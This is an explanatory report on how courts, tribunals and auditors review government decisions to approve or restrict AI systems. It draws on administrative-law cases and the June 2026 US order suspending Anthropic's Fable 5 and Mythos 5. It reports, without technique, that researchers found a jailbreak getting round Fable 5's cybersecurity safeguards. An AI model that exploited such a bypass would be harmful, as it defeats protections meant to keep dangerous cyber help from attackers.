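# Independent review of government decisions to certify or restrict AI systems

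## Who decides, who reviews, and what review can test

In an independent review of a government decision about an AI system, someone outside the body that made the decision examines it, usually a court, a tribunal or a public auditor. On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the order on June 30, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

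In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but disputed that a narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) justified recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users. A government can restrict a system without good reason, or approve one that it should have kept off the market. Both errors raise the question of who may say that the government judged wrongly, and on what grounds.

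The regulator is the public body that makes the decision, such as a ministry, an agency or a commissioner. In June 2026 it was the US Commerce Department. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter. The outside reviewer is any court, tribunal or auditor that examines the decision and does not answer to the regulator.

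### Approving, refusing, restricting and lifting

A regulator can approve a system, refuse to approve it, restrict a system already in use, or lift a restriction. The law sometimes treats these actions alike. Australia's general statute on challenges to federal decisions, the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977* (Office of Parliamentary Counsel), defines a "decision" to include giving, suspending, revoking or refusing an approval, and imposing a condition or restriction. It also counts a report or recommendation as a decision if another statute requires one before the regulator acts. If Parliament required a safety evaluation before each approval, the evaluation itself could therefore be challenged.

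Whether a regulator refuses, restricts or approves a system determines who has a reason to complain and what a successful challenge achieves. A developer that successfully challenges a refusal may gain little, since the system stays off the market until the regulator decides again. A restriction hurts existing customers as well as the developer, and removing it makes the system available again. The developer has no reason to challenge an approval, so any challenge has to come from somebody who fears the system, and that person may lack standing, the legal right to bring a case. The Australian Act gives standing to a person whose interests the decision adversely affects, which can include people other than the developer. Anthropic did not contest the June order in court, but the law firm HSF Kramer reported that Legion, an Anthropic customer, did. Legion is a legal technology company whose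 Canadian staff had lost access.

Lifting a restriction on an AI system can amount to approving it. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes a post in which the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, described the work that ended the June order as an effort to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Someone who thought the model dangerous would have had as much reason to question the decision to lift the order as Anthropic had to question the order itself.

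### The parts of a threshold decision

Many decisions about AI systems depend on a safety threshold, the level of measured risk or performance a system must meet before the regulator allows it. Finding that a model passed or failed involves five separate judgements, and a regulator can get one wrong and the others right.

The statute sets the legal test. If the test is a broad phrase such as "unacceptable risk", someone has to decide what the phrase means and which kinds of harm it covers.

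The next step is to choose a threshold for when the phrase applies. A regulator might require a model to refuse a certain share of dangerous requests, or to give an attacker no more help than tools already on sale. The threshold may appear in the statute, in a general rule for all developers, or only in the reasons for a single decision. Sometimes there is no threshold. According to Anthropic, governments had no agreed standard in June 2026 for when a jailbreak called for action.

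Measurement determines which side of the threshold a system falls on. The result depends on which version of the model the testers used, which safeguards were running, how many attempts they made and what they counted as a success. For example, Anthropic's new filter blocked the technique behind the June order in over 99% of cases, but that figure covers only that technique.

The regulator must then infer a risk from the measurement. A model that finds software flaws under test may or may not make real attacks more likely. Anthropic argued that the model made little difference, because less capable models could find the same flaws. A regulator could accept every test result in that argument and still reject the conclusion, for instance if it expected the same bypass to work on harder targets.

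The last part of the decision is weighing safety against lost use, which is a question of policy that reviewers can't settle with a test. Anthropic's filter also blocked more harmless coding requests than before, and a ban deprives users of whatever benefit they were getting from the model.

### Merits review

In merits review, the reviewer decides the matter afresh and may replace the regulator's decision with its own. The Administrative Review Council's *What decisions should be subject to merit review?* (1999), a guide by the body that advised the Australian government on this subject, describes the reviewer as taking the place of the original decision-maker and reconsidering the facts, law and policy. The aim is the "correct and preferable" decision, where "correct" means lawful and "preferable" means the best of the lawful options on the facts. The requirement that a decision be preferable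 distinguishes merits review from other forms of review. A tribunal with this power could read the statute differently from the regulator, distrust the test, draw a different inference from it, or strike a different balance.

The Council considered decisions that apply to the community at large unsuitable for merits review, because they resemble legislation. A threshold that binds every developer would probably count as such a decision, while its application to one named model would not. Where a statute attaches an automatic consequence to an event, the Council would let a tribunal decide only whether the event happened. It also accepted that governments may exclude a few highly political decisions from review, and gave national security as an example. Even there, it preferred a minister's certificate in each case, laid before Parliament with the basis for it, to a blanket exclusion.

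### Legality review

Legality review, which lawyers usually call judicial review, tests whether the regulator made its decision lawfully, not whether the decision was the best one available. Under English law, the court examines how the regulator reached its decision, looks at the merits only as far as it must to judge lawfulness, and will not remake the decision (Hamilton and Padley, *Challenging regulatory decisions*, 2025). The usual grounds include unfair procedure, misreading the statute, using a power for the wrong purpose, ignoring something the statute required the regulator to consider, and acting without evidence.

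A jurisdictional error is a mistake so basic that the regulator had no power to decide as it did. In *LPDT v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2024), the High Court of Australia explained that Parliament grants a power on express or implied conditions, and a decision that breaches one of them may lack the legal force the statute would otherwise give it. If it does, the law treats it as no decision at all. The court declined to give a closed list of these errors. Most count only if they were material, meaning there is a realistic possibility that the regulator could have decided differently without the mistake.

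A jurisdictional fact is a fact that must exist before a power arises, and a court may go much further in reviewing it. A few words in a statute can determine whether the regulator or the court decides if that fact exists. Suppose a statute lets a regulator ban a model if the model exceeds a stated level of risk. If a court reads that level as an objective precondition, it can take evidence and decide for itself whether the model exceeded it, according to an article on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' writing. If the statute instead lets the regulator ban the model if the regulator is satisfied that the model exceeds the level, the court asks whether the regulator really held that view and formed it logically.

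Courts do not always treat a technical limit as a jurisdictional fact. Clayton Utz's *The importance of jurisdictional facts for decision-makers* reports a case in which a judge set aside an approval for low-key tourism at Inkerman Station after finding that the necessary fact did not exist; the decision-maker's belief that it did was not enough. In the High Court of Australia's *Corporation of the City of Enfield v Development Assessment Commission* (2000), the classification of a building project was a jurisdictional fact because the law prohibited consent to "non-complying" developments. But the New South Wales Court of Appeal did not treat a height limit for buildings as a jurisdictional fact. According to the law firm Maddocks, the ruling means that an innocent mistake about whether a building complies will not by itself invalidate the consent. A developer or an objector therefore could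 not count on a court to redo the measurement, and a height limit is about as close to a numerical safety threshold as planning law gets.

Other legal systems divide legality review differently. In the United States, courts mainly use arbitrary-and-capricious review, in which they check whether the agency reasoned from the evidence before it to its conclusion. They also hear a much narrower type of claim, called ultra vires, that an official acted plainly outside any power granted. When an authority has made a complex technical judgement, the EU courts correct clear mistakes, known as manifest errors of assessment, but otherwise leave the assessment to the authority.

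All these tests leave room for deference, the weight a reviewer gives to the regulator's own view of law, fact or risk. DeWare (2020), a Canadian chief justice, distinguished deference from preference. Where a question has a single correct answer, she argued, a court may prefer the expert body's position, but the body's expertise cannot justify upholding a wrong answer. The distinction has some practical importance for AI, because finding the regulator's testers persuasive is different from declining to look at their tests.

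### Auditing a developer and auditing the regulator

In a performance audit, a public auditor examines how well a body did its job. The auditor reports findings and recommendations but cannot overturn decisions. An auditor can examine a regulator's whole practice, including approvals that nobody challenged, while a court sees only the case that a claimant brings.

People also use the word "audit" for tests of AI companies, which are easy to confuse with audits of the regulator. Anthropic says that before it launched Fable 5, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Those tests examined the developer, whereas auditors of the regulator would ask what evidence officials had when they issued the June order, whether they repeated the reported test, and whether they would have applied the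 same standard to another company's model. The developer's test results might be important evidence in such an audit, but they would not show the answers to those questions.

A reviewer can be independent of the developer but not of the regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tested Anthropic's old and new safeguards, is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the order. The center's findings may have been sound, but its testing was not an outside review of the department's actions.

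How far each kind of review reaches depends on which part of the decision is in dispute.

| Part of the decision | Merits review | Legality review | Review of a jurisdictional fact | Performance audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal test | Reads the statute afresh, subject to the courts | Corrects a misreading, with more or less deference | Decides whether the statute makes the fact a precondition | Notes whether officials followed the rules; gives no binding ruling |
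| Choice of threshold | May choose another for the case, unless a binding rule fixes it | Intervenes if the choice is outside the power or unreasonable | Applies a threshold fixed by law | May criticise how the regulator chose it |
| Measurement | May hear new evidence and make its own finding | Asks whether evidence supported the finding | Makes its own finding, if the result is the precondition | May examine methods, records and quality checks |
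| Inference to risk | May draw its own | Looks for a rational link | Reaches it only if the risk itself is the precondition | May ask whether the regulator tested its assumptions |
| Final weighing | Strikes its own balance | Polices the factors considered and the outer limits | Does not reach it | Usually leaves policy to the government |

### What the reviewer may see

A merits reviewer can usually take new evidence. Australia's general federal tribunal, the Administrative Review Tribunal, need not follow the rules of evidence, can summon witnesses and documents, and can require experts to testify together and respond to each other. In a dispute over an AI model, it could hear from testers whom the regulator never consulted. It can often consider events after the original decision, which matters when a developer changes its safeguards within weeks.

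A court reviewing the legality of a decision usually keeps to the administrative record, the papers the regulator had before it when it decided, although it may admit other material to show, for example, bias or an unfair procedure. In LPDT the High Court of Australia observed that, where the complaint is about the regulator's reasoning, the written reasons are often all the proof a challenger needs. A new test showing that the model was safe all along would be strong evidence before a tribunal, but it might not count as evidence before a court unless the model's safety was a jurisdictional fact.

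This makes written reasons important. In many cases a person with standing under the 1977 Act can demand a statement of the regulator's findings, the evidence for them and the reasons for the decision, and a court can order a fuller statement if the first is inadequate. The Attorney-General can withhold information by certifying that its release would prejudice security or defence. In Britain, as Hamilton and Padley explain, the court can examine such material in a closed hearing, with special advocates representing the party who may not see it. A company may then lose its case without learning exactly what its model is alleged to have done.

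An auditor works from the files and interviews that the governing law allows. It can therefore learn of internal drafts and staff disagreements that would never have reached a court.

### What the reviewer may do afterwards

After merits review, the tribunal may affirm the decision, vary it, or set it aside and substitute its own. It may also remit the decision, which means sending it back for the regulator to make again. In Australia, a substituted decision counts for most purposes as the regulator's own and normally takes effect from the date of the original.

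A court that finds a decision unlawful will normally cancel its legal effect and send the matter back to the regulator, which must decide again but may lawfully reach the same result for better reasons. The court can also declare what the law is, or order the regulator to take or stop a particular action. Under the Australian Act, a challenge does not by itself suspend the decision, but the court may suspend it while the case runs. For a model with a commercial life of a few months, the ruling on suspension could matter more than the final one.

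Sometimes one statute provides both kinds of review. Under Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021, a company can challenge an order blocking a deal only by judicial review, but it has a full appeal on the merits against a fine. A court can therefore replace the minister's decision on a fine with its own, but not the minister's judgement of the security risk.

### How legality review gets drawn into the merits

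The line between the two kinds of review is fairly clear in principle, but it blurs when a judge applies particular grounds, such as unreasonableness. Under the 1977 Act, a court may set aside a decision that is so unreasonable that no reasonable person could have made it. To apply that test, a judge has to look at the result and at what the regulator gave up to get it. A wide range of outcomes will pass the test, but the judge still has to decide where that range ends.

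A complaint that the regulator ignored a relevant matter can also call its reasoning into question. For example, officials might ban a model without considering whether existing tools offer an attacker the same help. If the statute requires them to consider this, they have acted unlawfully, and a court can say so without deciding how much weight the comparison deserves. But when the regulator has to consider the comparison seriously, it may find its original inference hard to defend.

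Courts come closest to technical testing when they review a claim that a regulator made a finding without evidence. The 1977 Act limits this ground to two situations. In the first, the law required the regulator to establish a particular matter, and the regulator had nothing from which it could reasonably be satisfied of that matter. In the second, the regulator based its decision on a particular fact that did not exist. If officials ban a model because they believe a certain bypass works, and a challenger argues that it does not, the judge has to find out whether it does.

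*Minister for Immigration and Citizenship v SZMDS*, another Australian High Court case, records a worry that overbroad review of fact-finding would turn into merits review, which the courts may not undertake. LPDT shows how a court tries to avoid this. A tribunal had refused to restore a man's visa after weighing considerations prescribed by a ministerial direction. One concerned types of crime that the government regards very seriously. Everyone accepted that his convictions were for other types of crime, yet the tribunal held that this consideration pointed strongly towards very serious offending. The Full Federal Court agreed that this and other findings were errors, but thought they had not affected the outcome. The High Court disagreed, quashed the refusal and ordered the tribunal to decide again, without itself deciding whether he should have the visa.

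A safety decision that balances many factors would raise the same difficulty. AUSPUBLAW's *What If?*, a commentary on the case, describes materiality as a counterfactual question about what would have happened without the error. To answer with confidence, a judge would have to weigh all the factors again, which is the regulator's job. The High Court avoided this by setting a low threshold, under which the challenger need show only that the result could realistically have been different, not that it would have been. The court conceded that the point at which judicial review becomes merits review "may not always be clear", but insisted that judges must not cross it.

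## Nuclear licensing and how American courts treat technical safety judgements

American judges worked out much of their approach to technical safety decisions in disputes over nuclear power. Nuclear regulators must judge the risk of events that have rarely or never happened, such as a meltdown or a leak from waste buried for thousands of years, and must decide long before anyone can check their predictions. Courts review these judgements under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the general statute on how federal agencies act. It requires judges to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious", words that leave open how closely a judge should examine the science.

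### Review inside the Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has licensed civil reactors in the United States since 1975, when it took over from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Atomic Energy Act requires it to find that a reactor will provide "adequate protection" to public health and safety, a broad standard that Congress did not define numerically. NRC staff review each application, and others inside the agency then check their work.

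The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is a panel of up to 15 scientists and engineers. The Commission appoints them, but they do not answer to the staff who assess applications. The committee reviews applications to build or operate a power reactor and reports on safety. Its report goes into the public record, apart from any classified material, so opponents of a licence can see where the committee disagreed with the staff. The Commission does not have to follow the committee's advice. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee to the minimum the law requires, and to limit its licensing reviews to issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy".

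An Atomic Safety and Licensing Board works more like a court. It usually has three members, one with legal experience and two with technical training. It holds a hearing when someone the licence would affect raises a specific objection supported by facts or expert opinion. The board hears evidence from both sides, and the applicant has to prove that the reactor meets the rules. The losing side can ask the Commission to review the result and can then go to a federal appeals court. In *NRC v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court held that an opponent who was never admitted to the hearing normally cannot challenge the licence in court.

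A board can examine a safety judgement far more closely than a court can. It has expert members, takes new evidence and makes its own findings, which brings it close to merits review. But the boards and the committee are not outside reviewers, since the Commission appoints their members and makes the agency's final decision. A board must also accept the Commission's general rules. Objectors can ask for an exception in special circumstances, but otherwise they cannot use a hearing on one reactor to argue that a rule is wrong. The long litigation over nuclear waste began when the Commission put an assumption about waste into a rule.

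### Bazelon, Leventhal and leaded petrol

The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit hears many challenges to federal agencies. In the 1970s two of its judges, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, disagreed about how a judge without scientific training should review a technical record. Their best-known exchange came in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about petrol.

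The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict a fuel additive if its emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". The head of the EPA took this to mean a significant risk of harm, and ordered refiners to cut the lead in petrol in steps over five years. Lead manufacturers and refiners argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm. This was hard to prove because people also took in lead from food and old paint, and lead in the blood looks the same whatever its source. A panel of three judges set the rules aside by two votes to one, but the full court of nine reheard the case and upheld them by five to four.

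Judge Skelly Wright's majority opinion worked through the studies one by one. In one experiment, volunteer prisoners lived in a sealed chamber for 23 hours a day. Among those who breathed air with 10.9 micrograms of lead per cubic metre, average blood lead rose from about 20 to 37 micrograms per 100 grams in 18 weeks. Levels hardly changed in a control group on the same diet. The companies objected that even air this polluted had not pushed anyone past the warning level of 40. Wright replied that they were in effect complaining that the researchers had stopped before they poisoned their subjects, and that the EPA was worried about exposure over a lifetime.

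Bazelon voted with the majority but called it "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to review mathematical and scientific evidence. He warned that judges with opposing views would each reach plausible but simplistic conclusions about which studies mattered. He wanted courts to insist on procedures that would expose an agency's reasoning to scientists and the public, who could find mistakes that judges would miss. He accepted that a court might still strike down an irrational decision. He also criticised the EPA's files, which were so disorganised that the judges had to work out when evidence had arrived and whether anyone had been able to comment on it.

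Leventhal, who also voted to uphold the rules, read Bazelon as telling judges to give up substantive review whenever a case was technical. He favored restraint but not "abdication", arguing that Congress had given agencies broad powers on the understanding that courts would check how they used them. He said judges already learned enough science to decide patent cases and needed less of it to review an agency, because they had to ask only whether its decision was irrational or discriminatory. He thought having no judicial review would be better than a "charade" in which judges did not look at the evidence.

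Ethyl gives each of them some support. Nine judges read the same documents and split almost evenly over whether the evidence was good enough. Judge Malcolm Wilkey, in dissent, found gaps in the EPA's logic and quoted several government departments, including the White House science office, that had told the agency its case was weak. This is roughly what Bazelon had predicted. But Leventhal thought the panel that first struck down the rules had understood the science well enough and had wrongly demanded more certainty than the field could offer. If he was right, a clearer legal standard would have helped the panel more than scientific training.

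### Vermont Yankee and the limits of procedure

Bazelon soon had a chance to apply his approach to nuclear waste. In 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had adopted Table S-3, which estimated the resources used and the pollution released in supplying one reactor with fuel for a year and disposing of the waste. Licensing boards had to use these figures when they weighed a reactor's environmental effects, and could not hear further argument about them. As the U.S. Supreme Court later explained in *Baltimore Gas and Electric Co v. Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc* (1983), the original table had no figure for the long-term effects of storing the most dangerous waste, because the Commission's staff believed that engineers would find a way to isolate it completely. Lawyers came to call this the zero-release assumption.

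The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, challenged the table and the licence of the Vermont Yankee power plant. In 1976 Bazelon, writing for the D.C. Circuit, held that the Commission's procedures for examining waste disposal were inadequate. The Commission's main evidence was a statement of about 20 pages by one of its own officials, whom opponents could not cross-examine. Bazelon suggested several ways to test such a statement, including limited cross-examination and panels of outside experts with differing views. Judge Edward Tamm thought the procedures were adequate but agreed with the result because he found too little in the record to support the assumption.

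The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this ruling in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. NRDC* (1978). It held that courts generally have no power to make an agency follow procedures beyond those the statutes require. If they did, the Court reasoned, agencies could never predict which procedures would satisfy a judge, and would hold full trials on everything to be safe. In a companion case about a Michigan reactor, the D.C. Circuit had wanted the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to explain its concerns in terms a layperson could follow. The Supreme Court found no legal basis for this requirement either.

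The decision stopped judges from imposing the extra procedures that Bazelon preferred, although the justices shared some of his caution about judges. They warned the lower courts not to reopen Congress's choice to try nuclear power "under the guise of judicial review". They also preserved the kind of review that Leventhal had defended by sending the case back for the D.C. Circuit to decide whether the record supported the zero-release assumption. The same limit would apply to AI, so unless a statute required it, an American court could not order a regulator to let a developer cross-examine the government's testers or to convene an outside panel before banning a model. The court could still review whether the tests in the record supported the ban.

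### Baltimore Gas and the frontiers of science

By 1979 the NRC had revised the table twice. The final version still assumed that buried waste would never escape once the store was sealed, but the agency now admitted that this was uncertain because, for example, water might get in and dissolve the waste. Boards could hear evidence about the health effects of the releases in the table, but they could not consider the risk that a store would fail. *Vermont Yankee Revisited* (McChesney, 1983) reports that the disputed line covered 11 million curies (a measure of radioactivity) of waste per plant per year, and that the waste would need about 250,000 years to become harmless.

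In 1982 the D.C. Circuit struck the rule down again, in another opinion by Bazelon. He could no longer overturn it on procedural grounds, so he reviewed its substance. If the assumption was a finding of fact, he held, it was a "clear error of judgment", because the NRC itself accepted studies that cast doubt on whether anyone could build a permanent store and whether it would work. If it was only a way of dividing up the agency's work, he held, it violated the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) by keeping a real risk out of every licensing decision. NEPA requires agencies to study and disclose the environmental effects of what they approve. Wilkey dissented and accused the majority of replacing the agency's conclusion with its own.

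The two judges had reversed positions since Ethyl, where Wilkey had found the agency's evidence inadequate and Bazelon had urged restraint. In Ethyl the EPA had acted on uncertain evidence of danger, whereas the NRC was now discounting a danger it admitted was uncertain. Each judge could have defended the change. Bazelon relied on doubts the NRC had conceded, so he did not have to weigh one study against another, and Wilkey had objected in Ethyl to the EPA's procedures as well as its evidence. Still, the episode suggests that a judge's view of a regulator's policy can affect how closely the judge examines its scientific evidence.

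The Supreme Court reversed the D.C. Circuit in 1983, without dissent, in an opinion by Justice Sandra Day O'Connor. The Court noted that when the NRC announced the rule, it had summarised the main uncertainties, judged the chance of intrusion into a store to be small, and called the evidence that it could find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". Staff studies discussed the doubts in more detail. The NRC had therefore disclosed the uncertainty, considered it, and concluded that it was too small to change the decision on any single reactor. The Court then had only to decide whether the agency had considered the relevant factors and rationally connected the facts to its choice.

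McChesney sets out the three reasons O'Connor gave for finding that it had. First, the table had a limited purpose, as nobody was using it to choose a disposal method or approve a store. Second, the assumption was one figure in a table that the NRC had deliberately designed to overstate environmental harm. Third, the NRC was making predictions within its special expertise "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential". A judge is no better able than the agency to find out what a store will do in 10,000 years, and Congress had given the agency the job of predicting it. EU courts defer to regulators in a similar way under the manifest error test.

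Lawyers have quoted the phrase about the frontiers of science far more often than the facts of the case. The NRC used the zero-release assumption only to compare the costs and benefits of individual reactors, and it would assess the safety of a waste store when someone applied to build one. A regulator that approved an AI model because of one optimistic assumption, with nothing elsewhere to offset it, would have a weaker claim to the same deference. The Court also distinguished scientific predictions from "simple findings of fact". How often a jailbreak worked in a series of tests is a finding of fact, whereas how much damage attackers would do with it is a prediction.

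McChesney found the outcome troubling but hard to fault. The NRC had given only summary treatment to very large uncertainties, and she asked what an agency would be unable to hide if it could do this. But NEPA required the agency to consider environmental risks without telling it how much weight to give them, and she thought Bazelon had come very close to dictating the result. She suggested that Congress might rewrite the law so that the duty to disclose and consider uncertainty grew with the size of the risk. An AI statute could adopt that rule without asking judges to evaluate models.

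Elliott (2021) argues that nobody has explained why frontier science needs its own standard of review, since ordinary review of an agency's factual findings is already deferential. He points out that the Supreme Court applied the ordinary standards to such questions three years before Baltimore Gas, in a case about benzene, a chemical that causes cancer. The Court struck down a stricter workplace limit. According to the leading opinion, the statute required the regulator to find first that the existing limit left workers at significant risk, and scientific uncertainty did not excuse its failure to do so.

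### State Farm's tests

Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Supreme Court ruled against a safety regulator in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). In 1977 the US government had ordered carmakers to fit airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 its road safety agency cancelled the order. Carmakers had planned to use automatic belts that drivers could easily detach, and the agency said it could no longer be sure that these would save many lives. Insurers challenged the cancellation.

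The Court listed the ways in which an agency's decision would normally be arbitrary and capricious:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- It gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence before it.
- Its decision is so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

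All nine justices agreed that the agency had failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. Even if detachable belts were useless, it could have required airbags, but it had not discussed doing so. By five votes to four, the Court also held that the agency had dismissed the belts too quickly. Surveys showed that belt use was more than twice as high in cars with automatic belts as in cars with ordinary ones. The agency doubted that this would hold for the general public, because many of the drivers with automatic belts had chosen them. The majority accepted that an agency may act under uncertainty, but held that it cannot justify a decision just by reciting "substantial uncertainty". It must explain the evidence it has and connect that evidence to its choice.

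The justices read the surveys and asked whether the agency's conclusion followed from them, which is close to what Leventhal wanted. But the remedy would have suited Bazelon, because the Court did not decide whether cars needed airbags and sent the question back to the agency for a better explanation. It also rejected reasons that lawyers had thought of after the agency's decision. That gives agencies a strong incentive to set out their reasoning while they are deciding, which Bazelon had tried to achieve through procedure.

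State Farm and Baltimore Gas can be reconciled by looking at how each agency handled uncertainty. In Baltimore Gas, the NRC admitted its uncertainty, discussed it and explained why it would not affect the licensing of a reactor. In State Farm, the road safety agency cited uncertainty as a reason to cancel a rule, and did not consider an obvious alternative. A regulator that banned an AI model would make the same mistake if it never considered whether a new filter or a limit on certain users would be enough. The same might be true of a regulator that lifted a ban. The carmakers in State Farm had argued that courts should review the cancellation of a rule as lightly as a refusal to make one, but the Court applied the standard for making a rule.

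### Loper Bright and the legal test

For 40 years, courts also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Lawyers called this Chevron deference, after a 1984 case. The Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If they conclude that Congress left a choice to the agency, for instance by using a word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable", they check that the agency stayed within its powers and reasoned properly. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (2025), courts still review many decisions under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard and remain particularly deferential on scientific and technical questions.

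In decisions about safety thresholds, Loper Bright mainly affects how courts review an agency's reading of the legal test. In Ethyl, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's view that "will endanger" meant a significant risk of harm, although it also thought that view correct. Today the EPA would have to persuade the judges that its reading was correct. An AI regulator that read "unacceptable risk" to include copyright infringement would also have to persuade them, however good its testers were.

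The choice of a threshold is harder to classify. If Congress wrote one into the statute, the court decides what it means. If Congress left it to the regulator, courts review the regulator's choice deferentially, but the reason for deferring is less clear. *Finding a Place for Expertise After Loper Bright*, an article in the George Mason Law Review, distinguishes skill in making policy-laden decisions from competence in science, and setting a threshold requires both. Testers can measure how often a model helps an attacker, but whether that rate is too high depends on the risks a society is willing to accept.

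Regulators have a reason to blur that distinction. *Rethinking Judicial Review of Expert Agencies* (2015) cites the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who argued in 1995 that agencies have political and legal incentives to present policy choices as science, a practice she called the "science charade". The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, in *Professor Aaron Nielson on the Dangers of a Post-Chevron "Science Charade"*, thinks those incentives are real and that the questions Loper Bright left open make the danger worse. The foundation advocates limits on agency power, but the incentive is easy to see, because courts now give no deference to a regulator's reading of its statute and may give a great deal to its scientific predictions.

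### Seven County and the prediction of risk

The Supreme Court returned to Baltimore Gas in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A Colorado county and environmental groups argued that the board should have done more to study the effects of the extra drilling and refining the line would bring. The D.C. Circuit agreed, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0. According to SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the Court held that the D.C. Circuit had failed to give the board the "substantial judicial deference" that NEPA cases require, and had wrongly read the statute to cover projects separate in time or place from the railway.

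Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, treated the deference in Baltimore Gas as settled law for predictive and scientific judgements. He also distinguished it from the issue in Loper Bright. Courts decide independently what a statute means, but they defer when an agency uses discretion that the statute gives it. Holland & Hart's *SCOTUS Reins In NEPA* (2025) describes the opinion as an instruction to the lower courts to make a "course correction".

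For an AI model, Seven County would be most relevant when a court reviews how the regulator inferred risk from test results and how much detail it chose to gather first. The case is less relevant to the final decision to approve or ban the model. NEPA specifies what agencies must study and leaves the outcome to them, so a court that defers to a NEPA study is not ruling that the project is safe. A statute that forbade the release of models above a certain level of risk would give judges a firmer limit to enforce.

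### Wages and White Lion and the refusal of a product

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025) is closer to product licensing. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may authorise a new tobacco product only if the applicant shows, among other things, that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health" (U.S. Supreme Court, summary of the question in *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C*, 2024). Two companies applied to sell flavoured liquids for e-cigarettes. The FDA refused because the companies lacked strong evidence that the flavours helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavoured products would. They needed that evidence to outweigh the flavours' appeal to young people.

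The companies complained that the FDA had changed its demands. Its guidance had suggested that they might not need long-term studies, but it then turned them down for lacking good evidence of that kind. The Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit called this a "regulatory switcheroo", but the Supreme Court unanimously threw out its ruling, as Howe reports in *Court tosses out lower-court ruling against FDA in flavored vape dispute*. The justices found the refusals consistent enough with the guidance. An agency that changes its position must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and take account of people who relied on the old position.

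The case bears on the choice of threshold, especially how much proof a regulator can demand. Where the applicant has to prove safety, doubt counts against the applicant, and the regulator does not have to show that the product is dangerous. In Baltimore Gas, deference had helped a regulator that was willing to license reactors despite its doubts. Deference can therefore protect a cautious regulator or a permissive one, and the statute's burden of proof may matter more to a developer than the standard of review.

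The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans were important, but then did not consider the plans these companies submitted. The Fifth Circuit refused to treat this as harmless error. The Supreme Court held that the Fifth Circuit had used the wrong test and sent the question back (Faegre Drinker, *Supreme Court Decides Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion*, 2025). Harmless error raises much the same problem as materiality in Australia. A developer who proves that officials never read its account of a model's safeguards may still face the argument that the officials would have refused the model anyway.

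## The June 2026 US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

American courts could examine the evidence behind decisions on nuclear waste, seat belts and vaping liquids because Congress had opened those decisions to review under standards like those in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Congress has largely exempted export controls from the APA. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, ten days after President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that disclaimed any new licensing power.

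### From the executive order to the shutdown

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency, which runs US signals intelligence, decides whether a model qualifies. Officials also had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

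Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The disclaimer applied only to that part, and another clause left every agency's existing legal powers intact. Those included the Commerce Department's power to require licences for exports.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Both run on the same underlying model, which Anthropic considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for general use and came with filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners doing defensive security work could use it.

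Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that the government's and Anthropic's sides disagree about what happened next. According to David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. Sacks considered the weakness serious enough for the model to work as a cyber weapon. Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique, which exposed a few minor, already known flaws.

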